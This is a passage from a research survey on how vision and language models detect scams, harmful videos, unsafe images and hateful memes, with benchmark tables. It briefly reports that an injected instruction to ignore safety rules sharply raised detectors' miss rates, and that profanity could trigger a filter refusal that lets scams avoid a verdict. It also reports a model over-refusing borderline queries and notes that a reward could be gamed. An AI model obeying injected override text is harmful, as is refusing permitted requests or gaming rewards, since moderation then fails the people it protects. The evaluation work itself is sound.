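| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.0 | 33.6 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Grok 3 | 48.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 14.4 |

Zhou finds it paradoxical that the models detected the most carefully checked attacks most easily. These attacks were likely easier to detect because their templates follow well-known fraud scripts that appeared in the models' training data. Some of the emails written without a template may also contain no signs of fraud. They are labelled as fraudulent because the instruction was to write an attack, but if the text is little more than a polite greeting, "not fraudulent" is a reasonable answer.

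Every item in these sets is an attack, so a model that flagged everything would score perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1% miss rate therefore doesn't show how many genuine invitations it would reject. It missed 14% of the images, so it at least did not flag those indiscriminately.

An attacker can also address the model directly. When Zhou added an instruction to ignore safety rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro's miss rate rose from 1% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 52% to 86%.

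### Scam videos and harmless lookalikes

To identify a scam video, a classifier has to compare what the video promises with what the viewer has to do for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, describe two videos that both offer free iTunes gift cards for about 30 seconds of app use. In one, viewers have to install an app before a supposed generator will unlock the codes. Only the other has a plausible source for the reward, since viewers earn credits for trying apps and exchange them for rewards in a catalogue.

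Their benchmark, MechScam, sorts 6,614 YouTube videos into six kinds of scam and six kinds of harmless content.

| Scam | Videos | Harmless | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewards, gift cards or game items | 214 | Warnings about scams and investigations | 294 |
| Automated trading bots | 363 | Financial news and analysis | 1,428 |
| Returns on money deposited with a platform | 325 | Education and tutorials | 1,351 |
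| Returns on purchased mining capacity | 448 | Ordinary products and services | 363 |
| Tokens that will supposedly gain value or pay dividends | 327 | Ordinary giveaways and discounts | 351 |
| Commissions for recruiting others | 507 | General content | 643 |

GPT-5.5 drafted the labels, and two graduate students who research fraud reviewed every one. The labels reflect what each video shows, not whether anyone received a prize or lost money. The collection omits videos that are no longer online, so it may lack many of the most blatant scams.

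Of the 888 harmless test videos, 543 are hard negatives, which closely resemble scams because they contain a possible scam element, such as a reward tied to an action. In November 2026, the researchers gave each model twelve frames, the title, the description and the speech transcript. The category score is the macro-F1 over all twelve categories, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | False-positive rate on hard negatives | Category score |
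|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 89.2 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.3 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.9 | 8.6 | 14.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.8 | 21.8 | 34.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on labels | 87.4 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ScamCourt | 85.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 77.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 74.1 | 11.4 | 18.4 | 40.7 |
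| GLM-4.1V-9B, fine-tuned on labels | 85.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 76.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, ScamCourt | 89.9 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 79.1 |

The published rates imply that practically all the false alarms from the three commercial models were on hard negatives. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, raised about 76 false alarms across all the harmless videos and about 76 on the hard negatives alone. If the harmless examples had been only cooking videos and product reviews, these models would have looked almost perfect. If 1% of videos were scams and the harmless ones resembled this test set, about 9% of the videos that Claude Opus 5.5 flagged would be scams.

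A model can correctly flag a video as a scam but misidentify the type of scam. Qwen3-VL-235B separated scams from harmless videos with 88% accuracy, close to the commercial models, but its category score was about 20 points lower than theirs. The commercial models also had trouble with some schemes. One video combined commentary on the price of the cryptocurrency Luna with an invitation to buy and an offer described as risk-free, and all three models classified it as financial news.

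### Prosecution and defence

ScamCourt, the researchers' own method, uses one small VLM to argue both sides. The prosecution argues that the video is a scam and names the mechanism, while the defence argues for a harmless category. Each side presents an opening and then answers the other's, citing words from the video or numbered frames. Software checks that each quotation appears in the source and that each cited frame exists. A separately trained judge then sees the video and the arguments, and chooses the label and category.

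The software check catches invented quotations but can't determine whether a real quotation supports the conclusion, so the judge decides that. In one test case, a speaker offered viewers a chance to win a $50 Walmart gift card if they liked, subscribed and commented. The prosecution called this a solicitation that exchanges action for reward. The defence replied that the video didn't ask for any payment, password or investment. The judge ruled it an ordinary giveaway, whereas GPT-6.1-sol had called it a scam.

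The opposite case was a video titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?", which GPT-6.1-sol mistook for an investigation. The description invited viewers to join through the speaker's own link, and the screen showed a scheme that promised daily profit on deposits. The judge connected the two and ruled the video a scam. Claude Opus 5.5 also classified it correctly, without a debate.

Debate alone helped little. When Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B to debate with itself, its false-positive rate on hard negatives rose from 35% to 40%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same videos lowered the rate to 7.6%. A judge trained on debates had a rate of 6.1% when it ruled without a debate and 4.4% when it ruled with one.

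Training mainly reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's false alarms, from about 194 to 24, while the number of scams it found fell from 396 to 372 of 436. Its d′ rose from about 2.1 to 3.0, so it became better at telling scams from harmless content, not just more inclined to answer "harmless". For GLM-4.1V-9B, recall also rose.

The debates helped more against misleading arguments. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write arguments for the wrong label that cited only genuine evidence from the video, then counted how often they overturned a correct verdict. The arguments did so in 8.5% of cases for the original Qwen3-VL-8B, 12.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2% with ScamCourt. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but also easier to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 changed fewer than 1% of their correct verdicts without such training.

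### Opposite results from scam-tuned text models

Two studies of text-only models show that training on scams does not always reduce false alarms. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, June 2026) used transcripts of fraudulent phone calls from the Korean police. On 1,426 harmless dialogues, two fine-tuned models with about 11 billion parameters, SOLAR and EEVE, each raised four false alarms. GPT-4o raised 38 and Gemini 2.0 Flash raised 351, though both are old models.

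In a second task, the models sorted fraudulent text messages into seven types. GPT-4o mislabelled 327 of 501 messages about overseas payment fraud, Gemini mislabelled 162, and SOLAR mislabelled 10. Both general models also mislabelled all 50 "voice spam" messages, while SOLAR labelled them all correctly. In these errors, the models mistook one type of scam for another rather than for a harmless message. Some of the gap may reflect how the police divide the types, which a zero-shot model has no chance to learn.

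Lu, Medeiros and colleagues found the reverse in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (May 2026). They extracted the text of 175,430 scam exchanges from Reddit screenshots and used everyday conversations from another collection as harmless examples. Mistral Fraud, a model fine-tuned on synthetic fraud transcripts, flagged 60.2% of the harmless conversations, which gave it the worst precision of the four models. GPT-5, since replaced, raised few false alarms but missed 18.8% of the scams. The general-purpose Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and flagging 0.5% of the harmless conversations.

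The harmless examples in the training data could explain much of the contrast. The Korean researchers matched their scam calls with a similar number of harmless dialogues, including financial consultations and simulated calls from real police procedures. A police officer and a fraudster posing as one may both mention a case number and a suspicious account. A model that sees both kinds of call in training has to learn what separates them, such as a demand to transfer money. Mistral Fraud was trained on synthetic transcripts. If few of these were harmless, or the harmless ones were easy to spot by their style, the model could have reduced its training loss by treating most conversations as fraud. Lu and colleagues do not describe that part of the data, so this is a guess.

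Results also depend on how closely the test data match the training data. SOLAR and EEVE were tested on dialogues from the same sources as their training dialogues. The scam calls came from police files and many of the harmless ones from public collections, so the models may also have told them apart by differences in transcription. Mistral Fraud was tested on chats and screenshots quite unlike its training data. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026), another text-only study, reports a similar weakness in a fine-tuned BERT, a small older language model. BERT performed worse than the best general models and had difficulty with scams unlike those in its training data.

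The base model also affects accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 86% after fine-tuning on the Korean dialogues, compared with 99% for SOLAR and EEVE.

GPT-5 probably missed scams for a different reason. All four models had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams, which begin with a friendly message apparently meant for someone else and only later bring up money. If the screenshot ends before the request for money, the text contains no promise or payment to compare. GPT-5's hosting service also refused to process 3.5% of the scam messages because of content such as profanity, so scammers could sometimes avoid a verdict by including profanity in their messages.

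## Harmful videos and hateful memes

A scam video is harmful on any platform, but whether a clip of a drinking game is harmful depends on the platform's rules and often on the viewer's age or culture. A model can therefore "miss" a harmful video because it failed to detect the harmful content, or because it used a different threshold for harm than the people who labelled the test.

### Four models on TikTok videos

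*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, August 2026) tests for both kinds of miss. The researchers set up accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. They used the accounts to scroll the recommended feed and search for terms related to harm, which yielded 36,971 videos. They drew 300 of these at random, 25 for each combination of country and age.

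Two native speakers per country labelled the videos independently, using 13 categories based on TikTok's public rules, and then settled their 59 disagreements together. That left 299 usable labels, 102 of them harmful, so harm was not rare in this test. Many of the videos were probably not in the annotators' own language, since the local language accounted for 11 to 21% of videos in the scrolled feeds and English for 30 to 48%.

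Each model received the 13 definitions and one of three inputs: the caption and an audio transcript ("text"), the same text with eight evenly spaced frames ("frames"), or the original video file without the caption ("video"). Newer models have replaced all four. The false-positive rates and d′ values in the table are estimates from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Input | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | d′ |
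|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 34% | 49% | 18% | 0.5 |
| | frames | 52% | 68% | 13% | 1.2 |
| | video | 58% | 59% | 21% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | text | 13% | 54% | 6% | 0.5 |
| | frames | 47% | 56% | 19% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | text | 12% | 50% | 6% | 0.4 |
| | frames | 24% | 57% | 9% | 0.6 |
| | video | 24% | 60% | 8% | 0.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | text | 20% | 51% | 10% | 0.4 |
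| | frames | 44% | 43% | 30% | 0.4 |

Adding frames raised recall for every model, but only Gemini also produced fewer false alarms. Mistral's recall more than doubled while its false-positive rate tripled, so the frames made it flag more videos without making it better at telling harmful videos from harmless ones. Judged by recall alone, the frames would seem to have helped Mistral more than Gemini.

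Gemini detected slightly more harm when given the video files than when given the frames, but it also raised more false alarms. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra footage, because the video runs lacked the caption.

The researchers also trained XLM-R, a small text-only model, on captions and transcripts from the same 300 videos. It reached 49% recall on held-out videos, far more than the VLMs did from text alone, but its false-positive rate was about 34%, so its d′ was no better than theirs. Training on a few hundred examples had mainly made it more likely to flag videos.

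Correct verdicts often came with a different reason from the annotators'. Gemini with frames found 52 of the 100 harmful videos. It named the annotators' main category for only 15 of those 52, and their second choice for another 13. Most of the mismatches were between closely related categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive content.

### Videos the model refused to judge

Gemini's safety filter blocked a few of the 300 videos, and Qwen's hosting service rejected 14 video files as too large. Saffari and Pierri left these cases out of the comparison, so refusals counted as neither hits nor misses.

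They did the same when they ran Gemini on about 5,300 further videos to estimate how common harmful content is. The filter blocked 64 of these videos when they were sent as frames and 57 when they were sent as video files. Twenty-three of the 64 came from a keyword search and could be assigned to a topic. The filter blocked about 4.8% of the search results for nudity and 2.6% for sexually suggestive content, but almost none for gambling or dangerous challenges.

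Counting every refusal and unreadable answer as harmful, or every one as harmless, moved the headline rates by at most three percentage points, which is a small error in a survey. But a moderation system has to decide what to do with each blocked video, and if it lets them through by default, some of the most explicit videos will go unchecked.

### One feature changed

A single gesture or symbol can make an otherwise ordinary picture harmful. In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) built pairs of images that differ only in that feature. They started from real unsafe images in the LlavaGuard collection, which supplies a written safety policy and a reason for each label. GPT-4o wrote a short instruction for removing the offending feature, and an image editor carried it out. GPT-4o then answered roughly five yes-or-no questions about concrete details to check that the edit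 had changed only that feature.

This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the remainder by hand, leaving 1,510 pairs. In October 2025, they gave eight models the policy and one image at a time. The table compares four of the models on the pairs and on a balanced sample of LlavaGuard, with false-positive rates calculated from accuracy and recall.

| Model | Recall, LlavaGuard | Recall, pairs | False-positive rate, LlavaGuard | False-positive rate, pairs |
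|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.9% | 64.2% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 51.2% | 43.6% | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 39.2% | 10% | 13% |
| InternVL3-14B | 31.6% | 20.9% | 7% | 5% |

All eight models had lower recall on the pairs. Most often, a model that got a pair wrong called both images safe.

Helbling and colleagues checked whether a badly placed threshold explained the low recall. They took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from four open models and plotted recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. If the threshold were the only problem, the curve for the pairs would match the curve for LlavaGuard. The curves for the pairs were lower across a range of thresholds, so the models discriminated less well on them.

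The threshold was also badly placed for at least some models. InternVL3-14B's recall and false-positive rate on the pairs give a d′ of about 0.8 and a criterion of about 1.2, which indicates a strong bias towards answering "safe". Under the usual bell-curve assumption, a neutral threshold would raise its accuracy from 58% to about 66%, still leaving about a third of the verdicts wrong.

Helbling and colleagues suggest that the image encoder can't reliably distinguish two such similar pictures. In LLaVA 1.5, pairs with more similar features produced more errors. But the models classified each image separately, and the unsafe image in each pair is the unedited original, so the existence of a safe version can't have lowered recall. More likely, the procedure selected images whose danger lies in one small, removable detail, which is easy to miss in any setting. Except for GPT-4o, the models raised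 hardly more false alarms on the edited images than on ordinary safe images.

Adding the edited safe images from these pairs to training sets of 2 to 32 images per class also improved the performance of simple classifiers on unseen LlavaGuard images.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

A photograph of a rooftop and a remark about wondering what falling feels like are each harmless alone, but together they may suggest that someone is thinking of suicide. To study such cases, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2025) collected 8,187 pairs of a real photograph and a written query in *VLSU*. Three people labelled each photograph, each query and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe.

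Apple's researchers tested eleven models in October 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest. The models in their detailed comparison were right about 90% of the time when the photograph, the query and the combination were all unsafe. Accuracy fell to between 20 and 55% when the photograph and query were each safe but the combination was unsafe.

When one of the models gave a wrong verdict on a combination, it had labelled both parts correctly 34% of the time. Palaskar and colleagues take this as proof that the model fails to combine what it understands.

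The figure probably overstates how much the model understood. A model would naturally label a photograph of a rooftop "safe" even if it missed the height and the edge, so a correct label doesn't show that it detected the detail that matters when the parts are combined. Some of the errors may be confusions between "borderline" and a neighbouring label. In the other 66% of errors, the model had already mislabelled at least one part, so improving how it combines parts would not by itself fix most errors.

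Instructing GPT-4o to assess the photograph, then the query, and then both together raised its F1 from 45.8% to 54.4%. The same instructions made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F1 stayed near 65%.

The models also over-flagged, often labelling a combination unsafe because one part was, for example when a disturbing historical photograph came with a question about its period. A separate test measured how often models refused to answer the query. With an instruction that stressed harmlessness, Gemini 1.5, an old model, refused 90.8% of the unsafe queries and 62.4% of the borderline ones, which deserved an answer. With an instruction that stressed helpfulness, it refused 53.9% and 10.4%. The wording mostly moved Gemini's threshold for refusing. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused fewer unsafe queries and more borderline ones when told to be helpful.

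### What meme datasets teach

Hateful memes often depend on the same kind of combination. Developers have trained models on large labelled collections of these memes, the best known being Facebook's Hateful Memes and MAMI, which covers misogynistic memes. If one social group appears mostly in hateful examples, a model can score well by reacting to the group's name.

In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark that makes this shortcut useless. They made 500 base memes using 25 techniques, such as sarcasm, disguised slurs and counterspeech (replies that oppose hate). They then produced ten versions of each that differ only in the group the meme is about. Of the 4,500 test memes, 67% are hateful.

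The table shows results from May 2026, and the scores are macro-F1. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and macro-F1 on the new benchmark, assuming every answer was a valid label.

| Model | Facebook memes | FBHM | Recall, FBHM | False-positive rate, FBHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 46.0 | 71% | 78% |
| The same, trained on Facebook memes | 74.1 | 45.5 | 72% | 80% |
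| The same, with LoRA on 500 FBHM memes | 68.6 | 46.3 | 70% | 77% |
| The same, with steering instead of LoRA | 76.0 | 74.5 | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 50.2 | 74% | 73% |

Bhaskar and colleagues describe a collapse of the trained models, but the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B did just as badly on the new memes, so training on Facebook's collection neither caused the weakness nor reduced it. The training added six points on Facebook's test, evidently from patterns that don't carry over to FBHM.

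Qwen3-VL-8B flagged a larger share of the harmless memes than of the hateful ones. A model that reacts to hostile words near a group's name would produce this result, because the hateful memes often use friendly wording while the harmless ones include counterspeech that repeats hostile words. The errors, as the researchers categorised them, fit this explanation. The missed memes included some with racial identity written as colour codes or an insult framed as compassion. Counterspeech and harmless memes in distorted lettering were common false alarms in all the models they examined.

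Pixtral, another tested model, did about as well as calling every meme hateful would. Its accuracy was 65.4% and its macro-F1 was 41.5, while calling every meme hateful would score 66.7% and 40.0.

The steering method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a learned vector v to its internal state h at each layer:

h′ = h + c × α × v

Here α is a learned strength for that layer, and c is an overall strength that the researchers choose afterwards. Training used 500 memes made from 50 base memes, none of which appear in the test. The method halved false alarms and found more hateful memes, whereas LoRA training on the same examples had almost no effect. But the test memes use the same 25 techniques as the training memes, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with this benchmark, which is also what made the Facebook results misleading.

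### A model trained for moderation

Alibaba's security laboratory has trained a VLM on a much wider range of moderation work. *Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen3-VL and published in June 2026.

Part of the training data teaches the model to recognise flags, logos, faces and small text, even when they are partly covered, distorted or tiny. Another part teaches what these things mean for a moderator, through questions that link a symbol to an organisation, its history and the relevant regulation, or an animal to its protected status. A model needs both skills to flag a banned cult's emblem on a phone's home screen, one of the published cases.

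The developers also look for categories that the current model confuses and retrieve similar images from them. They put several of these images into one prompt so that the model has to label them side by side. For example, a prompt may show a cultural symbol beside a prohibited insignia that resembles it.

The written reasoning in the training data is a weaker point because other models wrote it after being told the correct answer, as with some of the rationales for fake images. Automated checks and human reviewers then removed faulty examples.

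The table gives the published scores, out of 100, on eight collections. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were leading models in spring 2026 and now have successors.

| Collection | Qwen3-VL-32B | Yuvion VL-32B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOD (harmful objects) | 46.8 | 98.9 | 32.4 | 14.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful requests with images) | 74.7 | 100 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| LlavaGuard | 74.8 | 87.5 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
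| UnsafeBench (unsafe images) | 81.4 | 89.5 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| Facebook's Hateful Memes | 71.5 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 82.3 |
| MMHS (hateful tweets with images) | 52.5 | 67.6 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| ProGuard (unsafe queries and images) | 84.7 | 67.5 | 83.3 | 64.0 |
| EVADE-Bench (disguised violations) | 47.4 | 53.1 | 50.8 | 46.9 |

Yuvion VL's two largest gains, on HOD and MM-SafetyBench, are the least informative. The developers split each collection into training and test items, and the test items all appear to be harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100. Over the other six collections, Yuvion VL averages 74.2, compared with 68.7 for the model it started from, 70.1 for GPT-5.4 and 68.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. This advantage is solid but much smaller, and Yuvion VL was trained on examples from several of these collections, while the other models received only instructions.

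The gains on mixed collections such as LlavaGuard can't come from flagging everything. But the developers publish no false-positive rates for these tests, so it is unclear how much the training reduced missed harm and how much it changed over-flagging. The score on ProGuard fell by 17 points, although a version of Yuvion VL trained to reason before answering reached 95.4. General ability declined slightly, from an average of 83.6 to 81.0 across 23 other benchmarks.

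### Rewarding a correct verdict

Both kinds of error also appeared in an older experiment. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) collected 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as hate symbols and cyberbullying, for *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*. LLaVA-7B, a small model that was already old in 2025, chose the right concept from four options for 93% of the images on which it gave a usable answer, but it classified only 37% of the images as unsafe for settings such as social media. When the researchers described the same concepts in words, it classified 94.5% as unsafe.

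The model evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but often didn't apply it to pictures. In one image of cyberbullying, it described the person and the laptop but not the insult on the screen. The 93% is a generous measure of perception, though, because the three wrong options came from unrelated categories.

Qu and colleagues trained the model by rewarding its answers. The model writes an answer y, and a separate text classifier estimates whether that answer means "safe" or "unsafe". The reward is

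R = log p(correct label | y) + γ × length(y)

where γ sets the weight of the length bonus. Without the bonus, the model could earn the full reward by replying "No" to every unsafe image and explaining nothing. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed answer template and with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two given answers. The test used 345 unsafe images and 345 ordinary photographs.

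| LLaVA-7B | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 3.8% | 0.708 |
| Fine-tuned on a template | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.558 |
| Preference training | 31.3% | 1.7% | 0.656 |
| Reward-based training | 88.4% | 7.8% | 0.687 |

Reward-based training cut missed harm by three quarters but doubled false alarms. If 1% of images were unsafe, about 10% of flagged images would be unsafe, down from 12% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning produced fewer errors of both kinds, but it damaged the model's general ability, and its explanations rarely added anything to the template. It also transferred less well. On SMID, a collection of morally positive and negative images, its accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 67.4% for the original model and 71.8% after reward-based training.

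The safe images came from ImageNet and show everyday objects, so they are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. False alarms would probably be more common on news photographs or history lessons. The length bonus also rewards long explanations whether or not they are true, although human raters judged the new answers sounder than the old ones.

### Disputes about what counts as harm

Some of these errors may be disagreements about the definition. The TikTok annotators agreed on 80.3% of the videos before discussing them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.42 in France, 0.48 in Sweden and 0.65 in Italy. Gemini's agreement with the final labels followed the same order, at 0.29, 0.36 and 0.46. Gemini may therefore have done worst where people also found the question hardest, though the small samples and France's lower share of harmful videos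 could produce the same pattern. Counting how many of Gemini's 72 errors fall on the 59 videos that the annotators first disagreed on would test this more directly.

Saffari and Pierri's label also combines content that TikTok bans for everyone with content it only restricts to adults. They separate the two when reporting what each age group saw. A model that labels a mildly suggestive video harmless may be right for a 40-year-old viewer but wrong for a 13-year-old.

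Helbling and colleagues put the policy in the prompt, so no one can excuse a model's error by saying it followed a different rule, although people can still disagree about how the rule applies. Palaskar and colleagues label 41% of their combinations borderline, meaning that the content touches on a harmful subject without promoting it. When they compare their benchmark with others that have only two labels, they count borderline content as safe, so the scores still depend on a judgement that people can dispute.

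Two experts independently classified the 500 base memes, with a kappa of 0.84. This agreement is high, but both experts belonged to the team that designed the techniques. Four researchers also had to agree that each base meme worked for its intended groups. Readers who think the same joke means something different about men than about disabled people may not accept every label.

In Qu and colleagues' collection, three experts agreed well on whether an image showed a given concept. Categories based largely on OpenAI's content policy, rather than the experts' votes, determined which concepts counted as unsafe. Those concepts include the flat-Earth theory and the Illuminati, which models often classified as safe, as many people would. Context can also change the right answer. When the question placed the images in an acceptable setting, such as a historical documentary about extremist symbols,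 LLaVA-7B accepted only 26% of them.

The HOD test is the most open to such disputes, because its prompt asks whether an image contains harmful or inappropriate content without defining either term. A model may recognise a knife in a photograph of a kitchen table and still call the image safe. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 14.4 could therefore reflect a different definition as much as poor perception, whereas Yuvion VL had learned the test's definition from about 9,400 training images.

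That kind of learning can hurt performance when the rules change. Alibaba's developers tested this by stating revised moderation rules in the prompt. On Chinese examples with images, Yuvion VL-32B scored 48.3, ten points below the untrained Qwen3-VL-32B, while GPT-5.4 scored 67.3. The version of Yuvion VL that reasons before answering scored 62.5.

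## Fine-tuning on data where the rare class is scarce

Yuvion VL was trained on thousands of harmful images, but many operators have only a handful of examples of the item they worry about most. Fine-tuning on data with so few examples of the rare class can make a model nearly perfect on the common classes but worse on the rare one than it was before training.

### Information a model has but does not express

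*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) tested early VLMs on naming the objects in photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. LLaVA 1.5 named 22.8% of the photographs correctly. Its image encoder, CLIP, reached 74.8% on its own by matching each photograph to the closest class name. Comparing the probabilities LLaVA gave to all the class names, with extra weight on the image, raised its accuracy to 47.6% at best.

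The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the features in LLaVA's last layer. The probe was 77.1% accurate, so most of the information was still present there. When they fine-tuned only the projector on labelled ImageNet photographs, LLaVA's own answers became 85.7% accurate, matching a fine-tuned CLIP.

LLaVA's original accuracy closely tracked how often a class appeared in its training data. It was 82.7% on classes that appeared more than 10,000 times and 3.0% on classes that appeared fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes showed no such pattern. The labelled examples had mostly taught LLaVA to name visual patterns it could already distinguish. Captions that merely contained the class name worked nearly as well as questions with answers.

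Later work found a smaller gap, partly because the way models were tested had caused some of the original one. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 ImageNet classes. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best conventional classifier stayed at 90%. LLaVA-OneVision also gained nine points when software replaced answers outside the list of classes with the nearest listed name instead of counting them as wrong.

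Even so, some models still classify less accurately than their own vision encoders. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) used questions with five similar options, which avoids most formatting problems. Molmo, an older model, answered 68.4% correctly, compared with 86.7% for its encoder. Qwen2-VL was within five points of its encoder. In their training experiments, the first stage used captioned images, and training the language model as well as the projector during that stage added 5.5 points.

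The same thing happens with skin disease. In September 2026, *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared MedGemma-4B with its encoder, giving neither any labelled examples from the test collections. The encoder was more accurate by 10.3 points on average. MedGemma misclassified nearly all lupus images as a common skin cancer, although it could describe lupus in detail when asked in words. Adding to the prompt a description of each disease's visible signs raised accuracy on one collection from 16.7% to 24.0%. Attaching descriptions to the wrong diseases lowered it to 12.7%, so the content of the descriptions mattered, not just their length.

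A few labelled images can help considerably when a classifier is trained directly on the encoder's features. With eight images per disease, a linear probe on these features reached 38.4% on that collection, while MedGemma reached 20.7% with eight-shot examples in its prompt.

Probes can overstate what a model knows, however. In *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026), a probe trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state averaged 81.9% accuracy on three sets of medical questions, compared with 68.3% when the model was prompted. The probe was trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples, while the prompted model was given none, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers a dataset's writers favour, as the chest X-ray model trained without images did.

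*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can encode a correct answer in its middle layers and still output a wrong one. It used pictures altered so that the true count of something differs from the familiar one. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar count, a probe on a middle layer had favoured the true count in 62.5% of cases.

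*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) points out that training the rest of the model can do little if the encoder cannot separate the classes at all. A probe on the frozen encoder is therefore a good first test, and it takes little compute. A poor result suggests that a better encoder or better images are needed, although the probe may also do poorly just because it was trained on very few rare examples.

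Training on one task can also damage others. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on ImageNet alone, its accuracy on knowledge questions about the same kinds of object fell to 30.6%. When they mixed in LLaVA's original instruction data, accuracy was 49.8%, about 12 points higher than before fine-tuning.

The number of labels needed varies widely. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026), a study of text classifiers, found that a fine-tuned model needed 100 to 250 labelled examples to overtake Jev, a commercial zero-shot classifier, on hate speech, and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests. If one item in a hundred is dangerous, a random sample of 250 contains two or three dangerous items on average.

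### Common classes suppress their look-alikes

In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (October 2026), Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues at Amazon tested the effect of fine-tuning with so few examples. They took 20 classes, ten common and ten rare, from each of six image collections: food, birds, aircraft, dogs, wild plants and ImageNet. For birds, a common class had 29 training images and a rare class had one. For food, a common class had 750 and a rare class had five.

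Most classes came in look-alike pairs, such as chocolate cake and chocolate mousse, and the researchers made one class in each pair common and the other rare, but only in the training data. The test sets gave common and rare classes equal weight.

The six VLMs were small open models from 2025: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-2B. The researchers trained the language model and froze the encoder and projector. They took the class name with the highest probability as the verdict, so unclear answers could not affect the results.

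Training Qwen3-VL-2B with a prompt that listed only the class names brought accuracy on the common classes of the fine-grained collections close to 100% within one pass through the data. Accuracy on the rare classes fell below the zero-shot level and stayed there, and the drop was larger when the training data had fewer rare examples.

The researchers also wrote six prompts with short descriptions, for instance that a steak is flat and wide while a filet mignon is tall and round. They trained a separate copy of the model with each prompt and tested every copy with all the prompts. The table shows Qwen3-VL-2B's recall on the rare classes, in percent.

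| Collection | Training prompt | Oversampling, training prompt | Different prompt, average | Different prompt, best | Oversampling, best different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 40.8 | 57.4 | 46.3 | 59.5 | 71.0 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 75.7 | 78.9 |
| Aircraft | 35.5 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 46.1 | 56.2 |
| Dogs | 57.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet | 45.3 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 53.9 | 59.4 |
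| Wild plants | 9.8 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 42.1 |

Oversampling repeats the images of each rare class until the class has as many images as a common one. For birds, each rare-class photograph appeared 29 times per training pass. The repetition added no new information about the birds' appearance, yet rare-class recall rose by almost 17 points while common-class recall fell by less than one. The model must already have been able to distinguish many of these birds from their look-alikes.

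Changing the prompt after training also helped, which is surprising because a model usually does best with the prompt it was trained on. But the "best" column reports whichever of six alternative prompts scored highest on the test set. A user who chose an alternative at random would expect the average, which was 46.3% on birds, well below what oversampling achieved. On average, switching prompts also cut recall on the common birds from 91.5% to 84.9%, so recall over all 20 classes fell slightly. On food, recall for the common classes hardly fell.

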